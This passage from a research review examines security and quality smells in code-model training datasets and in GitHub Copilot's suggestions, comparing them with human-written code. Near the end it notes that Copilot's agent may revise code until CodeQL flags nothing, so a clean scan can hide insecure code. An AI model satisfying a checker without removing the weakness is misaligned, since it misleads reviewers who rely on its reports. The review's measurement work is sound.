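| APPS | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| CodeXGlue | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Code Clippy | 0.628 | 0.154 | 0.329 |

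The two corrections have opposite effects, but Code Clippy still has the most flags per readable sample after both. It has about 17 times as many as APPS, compared with 29 times before. Part of the gap with APPS must come from the greater length of whole files. The published totals don't show how many files would still have a flag without the `assert` rule, because a file with an `assert` may contain other security smells too. The 21.9% is therefore an upper limit for Code Clippy when that rule is excluded. For CodeXGlue the limit is 3.2% of functions, because only 8,115 flags come from other rules. That is not very far from the 1.0% that Improta and colleagues found in The Stack after removing the tests.

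Several of the other common flags are also mild. The second most common in CodeXGlue, with 1,389 cases, is for starting another program without going through the system's command shell. Siddiq and colleagues call this good practice because it blocks one kind of attack. Bandit still flags it, at a lower severity, as a reminder to check any input from outside. The second most common flag in Code Clippy is for using Python's ordinary random numbers, which an attacker may be able to predict. The example from the dataset picks a random list entry to check, and an attacker would gain nothing by predicting the choice, though the same flag would be serious in code that generates passwords. Nearly half of the flags in APPS are for `eval`, which is dangerous on a public server but less so in a competition solution, which normally runs once on input from the organisers.

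The security issues found in The Stack are more worrying. Among functions with such issues, 24% load stored data in a way that can be unsafe. Some Python storage formats can contain code as well as data, so opening an untrusted file may run that code. The other most common issues are SQL injection, use of `eval`, operating-system commands built from unchecked input, and outdated cryptography.

Tools also differ in what they classify as security issues. Xia and Alalfi list web requests without a time limit among the vulnerabilities Bandit found, but Semgrep classifies a missing time limit as a best-practice issue. Siddiq and colleagues used a version of Bandit that predates its rule for this, which may explain part of the difference between 6.1% and 5.0%. Xia and Alalfi had expected 10% to 15%, and they did not check the flags by hand.

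Two of Siddiq and colleagues' published figures conflict with their own data. The abstract gives 44 types of security smell across the three datasets, but the results table lists 64 types for Code Clippy alone, 53 for CodeXGlue and 15 for APPS. The total across all three can't be smaller than the number for one of them, so the 44 is either wrong or was counted in a different way that the study doesn't explain. The table also gives the share of CodeXGlue samples with a security smell as 5.32%, but 12,672 out of 251,820 samples is 5.03%. Siddiq and colleagues have published their scripts, so other researchers could repeat the count.

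### Files that somebody later fixed

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, used the history of each file instead of an analyser's rules. Programmers record changes to their code in a system called Git. It identifies every version of a file by a fingerprint calculated from the content, so identical copies have the same fingerprint in any project. A programmer saves changes as a "commit", with a short message that describes them. The method has four steps:

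1. Take the fingerprint of every file in The Stack v2.
2. Look it up in World of Code, a research archive with more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public repositories.
3. Check whether a commit in any project replaced that version with a newer one.
4. Search the commit's message for words such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and for CVE numbers.

If the message indicates a repair, Jahanshahi and Mockus assume the old version contained the flaw. The search across projects matters because programmers copy a lot of code. Suppose forty projects copy an image-reading file, and its original author later repairs a vulnerability in it. The maintainers of most of those projects may never learn of the repair. If one of the unrepaired copies is in The Stack v2, the method finds it because its fingerprint matches the version from before the repair.

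They applied this to the full dataset of 583 million files and to a smaller version of 87 million files, from which its makers had removed near-duplicates and some low-quality material. The percentages come from random samples of one in 128.

| | Full dataset | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Of these, files that a fix replaced | 17.3% | 14.4% |
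| Files that nobody changed after creating them | 58% | 53% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that about 3% of the files in the full dataset (17 million) and 1.5% of those in the deduplicated version (1.3 million) are versions that somebody later fixed. The improvement can't all be attributed to deduplication, because only 26% of the files in the smaller version also appeared in the list for the full one, although all of them should have.

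Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the entire deduplicated version for known vulnerabilities. They found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, that developers later changed in commits mentioning a CVE number. These commits mentioned 6,947 different CVEs. This rate is much lower than Bandit's, but the evidence for each case is stronger because someone had identified an actual vulnerability.

The number of affected files could still be too high or too low. It could be too high because a commit that repairs a vulnerability often changes other files too, such as a test or release notes, and the method counts the old version of each one that is in the dataset. Some commits may also not be repairs. The researchers checked 20 random "fix" commits, and three did not clearly fix a bug. The number could be too low because the search misses every repair whose message doesn't cite a CVE number, and every vulnerability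 that nobody has found yet. The 6,947 is therefore most useful as proof that known vulnerabilities remained in a leading training dataset after careful filtering. It is a poor estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities in the dataset.

Many of the repaired versions were available before The Stack v2 came out in 2024, since the median date of the commits that updated the files was June 2020. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose that dataset makers automatically replace old versions with newer ones, which would keep the amount of training data the same.

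They also regard files that nobody ever changed as a warning sign. Heavily used code rarely works perfectly at first, so an unchanged file has probably had few users. They present this as an inference that still needs testing, and there are obvious exceptions, such as a short script that does one job correctly and has no reason to change.

### Newer collections and undisclosed ones

These scans cover downloadable datasets, which developers seldom train on without further processing. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), a family of code models, the first stage of processing cut the volume of raw GitHub data by about 98%. The developers then used a language model to score the remaining files for qualities such as modularity, and removed those with low scores. A scan of the raw data would mostly have counted smells in files that were not used to train the models.

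Recent recipes filter code in ways that would change the smell counts, sometimes by accident. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) keeps repositories in most languages only if at least 20% of their code files import another file from the same repository. It also drops Python 2 code and places each file near the files it imports. The resulting collection should have far fewer unreadable files and undefined names. A hard-coded password would pass all three steps, because none of them depends on what the code does.

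*daVinci-LLM* (2026) requires a repository to have at least ten stars and then uses a small model to remove low-quality files. Popularity alone is a weak safeguard, since Code Clippy also required ten stars for many of its repositories and Bandit flagged more than a fifth of its readable files. The *daVinci-LLM* corpus also includes synthetic code, which language models wrote for training. None of the four scans covers such code, and its typical smells could be quite different from those in human-written code.

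The public collections are also growing quickly. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the training portion of The Stack grew from about 550 billion tokens in the second version to about 4.9 trillion in the third, which may include malicious code. Percentages from earlier versions may not hold for the third, which is nine times as large as the second and has newer code and different filters. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and counted 13 that deal with security problems in training code and eight that deal with maintainability. The review still relies on Jahanshahi and Mockus's search of The Stack v2 for known vulnerabilities in a corpus.

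Dataset makers face little outside pressure to run such checks. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that no standard for screening training code is widely adopted. Dataset makers therefore do not have to report how much of their data contains known weaknesses, malicious code or exposed passwords. Developers who use a dataset can trust its makers or build their own checks.

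Much less is known about commercial models. Copilot's makers do not publish its training data. Companies that let anyone download their models often withhold the data too, and Fujii and colleagues name Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples. Outsiders can't tell which repositories a company used, which files it filtered out, how much private or synthetic code it added, or how much weight it gave each part. The weighting can matter a good deal. In the recipe from *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Python makes up 23.5% of the repository data but 31% of what the model is trained on from that data, because the developers chose to favour it. A smell that is common in Python would gain influence in the same proportion, and a scan of the files alone wouldn't reveal it.

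The 5% from The Stack and the 97% from CodeXGlue are therefore not estimates for Copilot's training corpus. A company with strict filters might have much cleaner data than either, or it might have removed untidy code and kept insecure code that looks neat. He and colleagues add that without knowing where the training data came from, researchers can't reliably trace a model's output to its sources. Improta and colleagues ran into this limit even though they controlled their dataset, because the model they trained on the 4.4 million functions was a version of DeepSeek-Coder, which had already learned from two trillion tokens they could not inspect.

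## What prompting Copilot in controlled tests found

Outsiders cannot inspect Copilot's training data, but anyone with access to Copilot can prompt it and scan the code it returns. In one early test of this kind, about 1% of Copilot's suggestions had a security smell. In another, about 40% of the programs it completed were insecure. Most of the difference comes from the prompts. The first test used short exercises about numbers and text, while the second used tasks that researchers had designed around known dangers.

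### Short Python exercises

The 1% comes from a 2022 study by Siddiq and colleagues that included Copilot. They gave it the 164 prompts of HumanEval, a set of small Python exercises that OpenAI published to test Codex, the model behind Copilot at the time. Each prompt contains the first line of a function and a comment describing what it should do. For each one, they collected the suggestion that appeared in the editor and the first three from Copilot's list of extra suggestions, 656 in total. If the list had fewer than three, they counted the last one more than once.

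| Suggestion | Flagged by Pylint | Pylint flags per suggestion | Flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in the editor | 76 of 164 (46%) | 0.66 | 2 |
| First on the list | 84 of 164 (51%) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Second on the list | 80 of 164 (49%) | 0.78 | 1 |
| Third on the list | 75 of 164 (46%) | 0.69 | 2 |

Pylint flagged 315 of the 656 suggestions, or 48%. The differences between the rows are small enough to be chance, so they don't suggest that Copilot offered its tidiest code first. Of the 466 flags, 218 (47%) concern conventions and come from only three rules, which cover overlong lines, a clumsy way of looping through a list and a clumsy way of checking a value's type. Only 39 flags (8%) mark probable errors, all of them undefined variables. The abstract gives 18 types of smell, but the tables list 19, with 17 from Pylint and two from Bandit.

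One exercise asks for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The first line below is from the prompt, and Copilot wrote the rest.

```
def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold:
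                return True
    return False
```

The function works. It compares each number with every later one, so given 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2 and a threshold of 0.3, it finds that 2.0 and 2.2 are only 0.2 apart and returns `True`. Pylint flags the outer loop because it counts through the positions in the list and then looks up the number at each one. Python's `enumerate` supplies both together, so a programmer could write `for i, number in enumerate(numbers)` instead. Siddiq and colleagues recommend the same change for the inner loop, but it would be more awkward there because that loop starts partway through the list.

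This is a minor point of style. Pylint doesn't flag a more practical drawback, that the function compares every pair of numbers, which takes far longer on a long list than sorting them and comparing neighbours.

Some of the flags may come from the prompts rather than from Copilot. The researchers scanned each prompt together with its suggestion, so an overlong line in the text of an exercise could add a flag to all four suggestions. The number of convention flags is similar in every row of the table (57, 55, 55 and 51), which fits this explanation.

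Bandit flagged six of the 656 suggestions (0.9%), for `assert` statements and for outdated hash functions such as MD5, which turn a text into a short fingerprint. One HumanEval exercise is to write a function that returns the MD5 fingerprint of a text, so the hash flags are probably for suggestions that followed the prompt.

### Other rules and other units

*Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (2023) reports smells in 19 of the 164 solutions (12%) that a later version of Copilot wrote for the same exercises. It uses different rules, which include checks for commented-out code and for variables that share a name with a built-in Python function. Because both the rules and Copilot had changed, the drop from 48% to 12% doesn't show that Copilot's code had become cleaner.

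The results look even better when counted by line instead of by suggestion, because a single flagged line makes a whole suggestion smelly. *Examination of Code generated by Large Language Models* (2024) found that more than 98% of Copilot's lines broke no quality rule, and it cites an early-2023 study that found 94%. If violations fell at random in ten-line suggestions, 46% of suggestions would have at least one violation when 94% of lines were clean, and 18% would when 98% were clean.

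Scanners also flag few security problems in newer models' code for self-contained tasks. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) analyzes 65,663 Python programs from 73 language models using Pylint, SonarQube and the complexity tool Radon. Models that did similarly well on the tasks differed clearly in how maintainable their code was, while security findings "remain sparse". These results are for models in general, not Copilot, which adds its own prompts and filters.

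### Prompts built around known dangers

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested the preview version of Copilot available in August 2021. They started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and set aside seven that didn't suit their method. For each of the other 18, they wrote three scenarios, which are unfinished programs that don't yet contain the weakness but that a straightforward completion could make insecure. In one, Copilot has to finish a web application by writing the code that registers a new user and stores the password.

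The procedure had three steps:

1. Copilot proposed up to 25 completions for each scenario.
2. The researchers discarded duplicates and completions that would not compile, after repairing trivial slips such as a missing bracket.
3. They inserted each remaining completion into the program and checked the result for the scenario's weakness. CodeQL did this for 40 of the 54 scenarios, and the researchers judged the other 14 by hand.

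One further experiment used many versions of a single database task, and another used Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed weaknesses, Python | 29 | 571 | 38% |
| Listed weaknesses, C | 25 | 513 | 50% |
| Versions of one database task | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Chip designs in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 41% |

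The share of insecure programs varied widely between scenarios. In a Python scenario about redirecting visitors to another web page, none of the 18 programs was insecure. In a C scenario about requesting memory from the operating system, all 24 were insecure because Copilot never checked whether the system had granted the request. With a different choice of scenarios, the overall figure of 41% could have been far lower or higher.

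Pearce and colleagues made several choices that lower their count of vulnerable programs. They checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, so a login page with a secure database query but badly stored passwords could pass. If Copilot built a dangerous database command but stopped before using it, they counted the program as safe. They also assumed any undefined function Copilot called was safe.

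Pearce and colleagues also call code "vulnerable" if it contains a weakness, whether or not anyone could exploit it, which raises their count. One C scenario asks Copilot to turn three random numbers into text. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion sets aside 32 characters for each number, and the study counts this as insecure because a very large number can take up to 317 characters and overwrite neighbouring memory. But these numbers come from C's `rand` function, which on ordinary computers returns at most 2,147,483,647. With six decimal places, that takes 17 characters, so the text always fits. The code would become dangerous if somebody reused it for other numbers, so it is a security smell in the sense used here, not a vulnerability.

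### How nearby code changes the suggestion

The database experiment shows the prompt's influence most directly because the task stays the same. Copilot has to write a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions and returns the number removed. The two lines below show, in simplified form, a secure and an insecure way to delete the address.

```
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
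cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

The first line sends the address to the database separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data. The second pastes the address into the command, so a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address would delete everybody's subscriptions.

Pearce and colleagues changed one detail of the prompt at a time and counted the suggestions that allowed such an attack. The table gives seven of the 17 versions.

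| Change to the prompt | Insecure suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| A secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| An insecure database function added above | 17 of 18 |
| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| The note "fixed sql injection vulnerability" added | 12 of 25 |
| Misspelt words throughout the file | 13 of 23 |
| A well-known programmer named as the author | 4 of 25 |

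With about 25 suggestions per version, many of these differences could be chance, so they are too weak to conclude that asking for secure code makes Copilot's suggestions less secure, or that a famous name makes them more secure. The difference between 0 of 18 and 17 of 18 is much too large to be chance. Because the model continues the text it receives, an insecure query already in the file makes another more probable. Two companies could therefore use the same version of Copilot for the same task and get very different code, depending on what their programmers had already written.

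Wording had a clearer effect when researchers asked Copilot to repair smells. In *Copilot-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked Copilot Chat to fix 93 smells in Python code that Copilot had written. Copilot Chat fixed 34% when the prompt mentioned only a "problem", 65% when it mentioned a "code smell" and 87% when it named the particular smell.

### Why 1% and 40% do not conflict

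Neither SQL injection nor hard-coded credentials appear among Copilot's 656 suggestions in the HumanEval study, although Bandit has rules that could have flagged both. This is because most HumanEval exercises offer no opportunity for either weakness. A function that looks for close numbers in a list, for example, has no database, password or users. Copilot could evidently produce both weaknesses, since Santos, who co-wrote the study, lists them as examples from Copilot in *Choose wisely*, a set of slides about the study.

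In every one of the scenarios that Pearce and colleagues wrote, by contrast, the danger is already present. For any one weakness, the two kinds of figure are related roughly like this:

share of all suggestions with the weakness = share of tasks in which it could arise × share of suggestions with the weakness in those tasks

The share of Copilot's suggestions that are insecure depends on how common dangerous tasks are in everyday programming. Neither study measures this, because one study's prompts came from a benchmark and the other's came from the researchers. If Copilot gets 40% of dangerous tasks wrong, and 2% of a programmer's tasks are dangerous, 0.8% of all suggestions will be insecure. If 30% are dangerous, as they might be for somebody who builds login pages, 12% will be insecure. The 40% is also an average over three scenarios per weakness, and isn't weighted by how often programmers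 meet each weakness.

The 40% figure is therefore useful as a warning about code that handles passwords, files or input from strangers, but it is not an estimate of how much of Copilot's total output was insecure, even in 2021. The 1% figure is not very reassuring, because HumanEval hardly tests security.

### A later Copilot on the same prompts

In February 2023, GitHub announced a filter that uses AI to block common insecure patterns in Copilot's suggestions, including hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and unsafe file paths. Later that year, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated the 29 Python scenarios with Copilot version 1.77.9225 in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023). They report that the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3% (112 of 411).

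The starting figure for the share of insecure suggestions is slightly too low. For one scenario about hard-coded credentials, Majdinasab and colleagues list 1 insecure suggestion out of 22 in the original study by Pearce and colleagues, but that study reported 11 out of 21. With the published number, the 2021 share was 38.4%.

Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement. Pearce and colleagues had used custom CodeQL queries for four scenarios, three about hard-coded credentials and one about unpacking archives. These queries didn't work with the newer CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues ran different ones, and all four scenarios dropped to zero. The number of usable suggestions per scenario also ranged from 1 to 32, so some scenarios count much more than others in the total. The table shows the result recalculated from the published counts.

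| Method of counting | Insecure, 2021 | Insecure, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions together | 38% | 27% |
| All suggestions, without the four scenarios | 38% | 31% |
| Average of the scenarios, with equal weight | 41% | 21% |
| Equal weight, without the four scenarios | 40% | 24% |

Copilot improved on all of these measures, by 7 to 20 percentage points depending on the measure. Its top suggestion, which a hurried programmer is most likely to accept, was insecure in 11 of the 29 scenarios in 2021 and in 5 in 2023.

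The changes were also uneven. In the three scenarios about storing passwords, insecure suggestions fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46. The newer Copilot used stronger hash functions more often, although in one of these scenarios most suggestions contained errors and the researchers classed them as safe. In the three scenarios about reading untrusted YAML, a data format that can contain code, the insecure share roughly doubled, from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57. Results were mixed even for SQL injection, one of the filter's stated targets. Insecure suggestions fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16 in one scenario but rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27 in another.

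Either a filter that recognises particular patterns or a change of model could produce such mixed results, and testing from outside can't distinguish the two. Majdinasab and colleagues also removed duplicates more strictly, counting suggestions as the same if they differed only in names or comments.

### Interview questions and unit tests

In *A multi-dimensional quality evaluation of code generated by LLM-based tools* (2026), which Paul and colleagues summarise, Li and colleagues gave 2,613 tasks to Copilot and four competitors (Amazon CodeWhisperer, Tongyi Lingma, Tabnine and Codeium). The tasks came from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The researchers scanned the answers with SonarQube and CppCheck, an analyser for C and C++. In the statically typed languages (C, C++ and Java), nearly all the suggestions had smells. The average was 1.27 to 1.46 smells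 per suggestion, a range that is not specific to Copilot.

That is about twice the 0.71 Pylint flags per suggestion on HumanEval, but the languages, tasks and rules all differ. Li and colleagues left out smells that concern structure and naming, which makes sense because LeetCode supplies the name and outline of each solution, so these flags would partly measure the website's template. Including them would probably have raised the average.

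Another common request is for unit tests, short pieces of code that each run one part of a program and check the result. Unit tests can have smells of their own. For *Detecting Test Smells in Python Test Code Generated by LLM* (2024), Alves, Santos and colleagues had Copilot write 397 tests for four open-source projects. Only 194 ran without errors, and three detectors flagged 92 of those (47%) as smelly. Of the 30 test files, 21 (70%, though the paper gives 84%) had at least one smelly test.

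About three quarters of the smells (82 of 109) were "Assertion Roulette", in which a test makes several checks and none has a message to explain it. If the test fails, the programmer may have to work out which check failed. The smell matters less now because common Python testing tools print the line that failed. The prompts specified the functions to test, the kinds of case to cover and the testing library. Asking for a message with every check might have removed most of the smells.

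Alves and colleagues then showed six sets of the tests with the most smells to 20 practitioners, mostly developers and testers. In every set, 15 to 18 of them noticed unexplained numbers, which the detectors had flagged only 11 times in the whole collection. Such numbers are hard to avoid because a test has to include the expected result.

The 203 tests that did not run are arguably a bigger problem than the smells, and the surrounding code matters here too. El Haji, Brandt and Zaidman (2024), in *Using GitHub Copilot for Test Generation in Python*, found that 55% of Copilot's tests failed, broke or were empty when it worked inside an existing set of tests, compared with 92% when there were no existing tests.

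### The checks on Copilot's agent

The tests from 2021 and 2022 examined single suggestions from a product built on Codex. Copilot can now also work as an agent, which takes on a whole task, edits the project and asks a person to review the result. Since October 2025, GitHub has automatically scanned the agent's code (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). It uses CodeQL to look for weaknesses, checks newly added libraries against a database of known vulnerabilities, searches for passwords and keys, and has Copilot review its own code.

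If these tools find a problem, the agent tries to fix it before it asks for a review. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the checks are free and on by default, but a project's administrators can switch them off, for example if CodeQL takes too long. GitHub says one reason to scan early is that AI-written code carries the same kinds of risk as human code but is produced faster. In June 2026, GitHub extended the checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026).

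These checks probably catch many of the weaknesses that researchers found in 2021, but they also make that experiment harder to repeat. If an agent revises its code until CodeQL flags nothing, a researcher who scans it with the same tool will find very little, even if the code is insecure. The same problem affects a repair feature that GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) introduced in July. Copilot proposes a fix for an alert and reruns the analysis that raised it. A clean second scan confirms that the flagged pattern is gone, which usually, but not always, means the weakness is gone too.

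CodeQL also has gaps that matter here. Pearce and colleagues had to judge 14 scenarios by hand, including all those about missing login checks and poorly protected passwords. CodeQL has developed since then, and Copilot's own review may catch some of these mistakes. To find out how many remain, researchers would need a different analyser, human reviewers or attempted attacks on the finished program.

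## How generated code compares with human-written code

Copilot's smell rate is hard to judge without knowing the rate for human-written code on the same tasks. If Pylint flagged 60% of programmers' own answers to the HumanEval exercises, Copilot's 48% would look good. Several studies provide such a baseline, but they disagree about whether generated or human-written code has more smells. Much of the disagreement comes from which human code they chose and whether they adjusted for code length.

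### A thousand Java tasks

Paul and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 Java tasks from a benchmark they had built, half from textbooks and tutorials and half from Stack Overflow. Each task has a reference solution, either the textbook's answer or a highly rated Stack Overflow answer. They gave four models only the task descriptions, kept each model's first answer, and ran three analysers (PMD, Checkstyle and DesigniteJava) on the models' answers and the reference solutions.

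Codex's solutions averaged 35.84 violations each, compared with 19.38 for the reference solutions, an increase of 85%. The last column of the table shows the increase when the rules on alignment and placement are excluded.

| Author | Violations per solution | Increase | Increase without alignment and placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 19.38 | | |
| Falcon | 27.57 | 42% | 2% |
| Gemini Pro | 31.41 | 62% | 44% |
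| ChatGPT | 31.79 | 64% | 37% |
| Codex | 35.84 | 85% | 42% |

The average increase was 63%, but most of it came from layout rules. Checkstyle's indentation rule produced 11.1 flags per reference solution and 20.7 per generated one, and that difference accounts for 78% of the increase. Without the alignment and placement rules, the average increase was 31%.

The generated code had 73% more implementation smells, such as overlong lines and unexplained numbers, than the reference solutions. It also had 21% more design smells, which concern how classes divide up the work, but one rule accounts for that entire increase. The rule flags classes that nothing else uses, and it matched about once per solution for every model but never in the 1,000 reference solutions. Most answers to small exercises consist of one class that nothing else uses, whether a person or a model wrote them, so the difference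 probably comes from how the researchers packaged or scanned the two sets. Without this rule, the generated code had about 6% fewer design smells than the reference solutions.

Paul and colleagues' detailed results show no clear evidence that the percentage gap between generated and human code widened on more complex tasks, although their abstract says it did and the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) repeats this. Both kinds of code had more smells on complex tasks. The gap varied widely by topic, from a 139% increase for encapsulation (hiding a class's internal data) to a 17% decrease for regular expressions (patterns for searching text). These figures also need caution, because no topic has more than 6.9 violations per reference solution, while the average for all tasks is 19.4.

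Falcon's first place among the models is also doubtful. Its flag counts for documentation, resource handling and dead code are identical to those of the reference solutions, including 2,314 documentation flags in each set. Such a match is very unlikely across 1,000 separately written programs and suggests an error in the data. Falcon also solved only 47% of the tasks. Its correct programs averaged 32.1 violations, more than ChatGPT's or Gemini Pro's, while its incorrect ones averaged 23.7, so part of its low total comes from programs that failed their tasks.

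Codex dates from 2021 and the other three models from 2023, so the 63% figure is weak evidence about current tools. The human-written baseline is also probably tidier than everyday code, because textbook authors prepare their answers for print and Stack Overflow users vote for answers they find clear.

### Places where people had already failed

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) compared Copilot's output with human-written code known to be vulnerable. From a public dataset of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, they selected 153 that had been fixed by a change in one place. For each, they deleted the faulty lines and everything after them from the vulnerable file, then let Copilot continue.

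In 51 cases (33%) Copilot reproduced the vulnerability, and in 39 (25%) it wrote the fix that the project's developers later adopted. The other 63 answers (41%) matched neither version. Most of the classified answers were exact matches. Three graduate students judged the near matches without knowing which version was vulnerable.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. The study's design makes that result almost inevitable, because it only included places where a person had failed, which sets the human failure rate at 100%. If programmers make a certain mistake one time in ten, researchers could collect 153 examples from 1,530 opportunities. A second group of equally careful programmers, given only those 153 places, would avoid the mistake in most of them, unless the places were unusually tricky, and so would look far better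 than the first group. A fair comparison would also include places where people wrote secure code, to see how often Copilot introduces a vulnerability there.

The 41% of Copilot's answers that matched neither the vulnerable nor the fixed version can't be counted as safe, because nobody checked them for other vulnerabilities. Of the 90 answers that did match one of the two, more matched the vulnerable version. Copilot did worst on missing input checks, where every matching answer repeated the original flaw.

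Copilot reproduced the fix more often for newer vulnerabilities, in 41% of cases from 2019 and 16% from 2017. Its training data may have included the vulnerable or fixed version of some of these files.

### Functions from real repositories

Ordinary project code is a less extreme baseline. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares more than 500,000 Python and Java functions from GitHub with versions that three models wrote from the functions' descriptions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) adds C and covers 787,562 functions. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5, or ChatGPT, for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C).

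The researchers used Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy (an analyser for C) and switched off all rules about style, naming and documentation, so indentation can't dominate the results as it did in the Java exercises. But length matters a great deal, because the generated functions were only about half as long as the human-written ones.

Counting flags per thousand lines instead of per solution can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, a programmer writes a 40-line function that reads a settings file and handles a missing or damaged file, and an analyser raises four flags. A model writes a 10-line version without that error handling, and the analyser raises two. The model's code has half as many flags per solution but twice as many per thousand lines (200 against 100).

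The same reversal occurs in the real Java data. The table uses the published totals and average lengths.

| Author of the Java functions | Lines per function | Flags per function | Flags per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.1 | 0.91 | 65 |
| ChatGPT | 9.0 | 0.73 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.8 | 0.56 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.6 | 1.09 | 144 |

Code from ChatGPT and Qwen has fewer flags per function than human-written code, but more per line. In C, ChatGPT's code has 0.68 flags per function, compared with 0.80 for human-written code, but 47 flags per thousand lines, compared with 30.

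Counting problems per function suits someone deciding whether to accept a function, who may care most about how many problems come with it. Counting per line is better for judging how carefully an author writes. Neither count includes missing error handling unless a rule checks for it. Improta and colleagues believe that the generated functions are short partly because they leave it out, although nobody tested whether the functions work.

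In Python, whether human-written or ChatGPT code has more flags per line depends on a single Pylint rule. Human-written code has 118 flags per thousand lines and ChatGPT's has 95. But 47% of the human flags are for using names that begin with an underscore, which by convention are internal to a class. Improta and colleagues point out that experienced programmers often do this deliberately. Extracting methods from their classes probably causes some of these flags too, because Pylint may flag a method for using its own class's internal names when the class definition is missing. Without this rule, human-written code has 62 flags per thousand lines and ChatGPT's has 92.

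Old code can put people at a disadvantage in other ways. The Python and Java functions come from CodeSearchNet, a collection from 2019. About 10,000 of the flags on the human-written Python are for raising a new error without linking it to the original one. Python 2 had no syntax for such a link, so any of these functions written in Python 2 could not have included it.

The most typical flag in the models' code is for parameters that a function accepts but never uses. Human-written Python functions have 27,000 of these flags, compared with 33,000 for ChatGPT's, 112,000 for DeepSeek's and 213,000 for Qwen's. The experiment's design may explain part of the difference, because DeepSeek and Qwen were given the first line of the human function and had to accept its parameters even if they wrote a simpler version. ChatGPT's answers came from an older dataset, and it seems to have had more freedom,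 since its functions have longer names and fewer parameters than the originals.

Averages across models can be misleading. Cotroneo and colleagues report that in Java, the models produced on average 22,000 more flagged functions than people did. This difference is due to DeepSeek, which produced 155,000, compared with 76,000 for people. ChatGPT produced only slightly more than people, and Qwen produced fewer.

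### Security flags in the same functions

The researchers ran Semgrep's security rules on all versions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one flag.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Every model did worse than people in Python and Java, and the gap would be wider after adjusting for code length. In DeepSeek's Java code, 62% of the flags concern sensitive information in logs or leftover debugging code, which may be harmless in a demonstration. Much of the excess in Python is more worrying because it consists of possible command injections, which let an outsider's input run as an operating-system command. Semgrep found about 13,400 of these in ChatGPT's functions and 2,200 in the human-written ones.

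C looks like an exception largely because the human-written functions were about twice as long. Human code had the most high-severity flags, mainly for writing past the end of a block of memory, with 13,565 compared with 5,941 for OpenAI's model and 6,580 for Qwen. Per thousand lines, the rates were 1.8 for human code, 1.5 for OpenAI's model, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Qwen's result is too favourable because 16% of its C answers were empty or impossible to parse.

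### Current models

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions. They drew these from tasks where code from at least two of the older models had received several flags of the same kind. As a result, the flag rates for both human-written code and Claude's code are much higher than they would be for ordinary code.

| Language | Functions with a flag, people | Functions with a flag, Claude | With a security flag, people | With a security flag, Claude |
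|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's code largely lacked the short, repetitive style of the older models. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about four fifths as long in C. Claude's code had 933 non-security flags in total, and the human code had 947. Per line, Claude's code had about 15% fewer of these flags than the human code in Python and 23% more in Java and C.

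The security gap remained at least in Python, where it is too large to be chance. The difference could be chance in Java and is borderline in C. High-severity flags also rose in Python, from 1.5% to 7.5% of functions, but not in Java or C.

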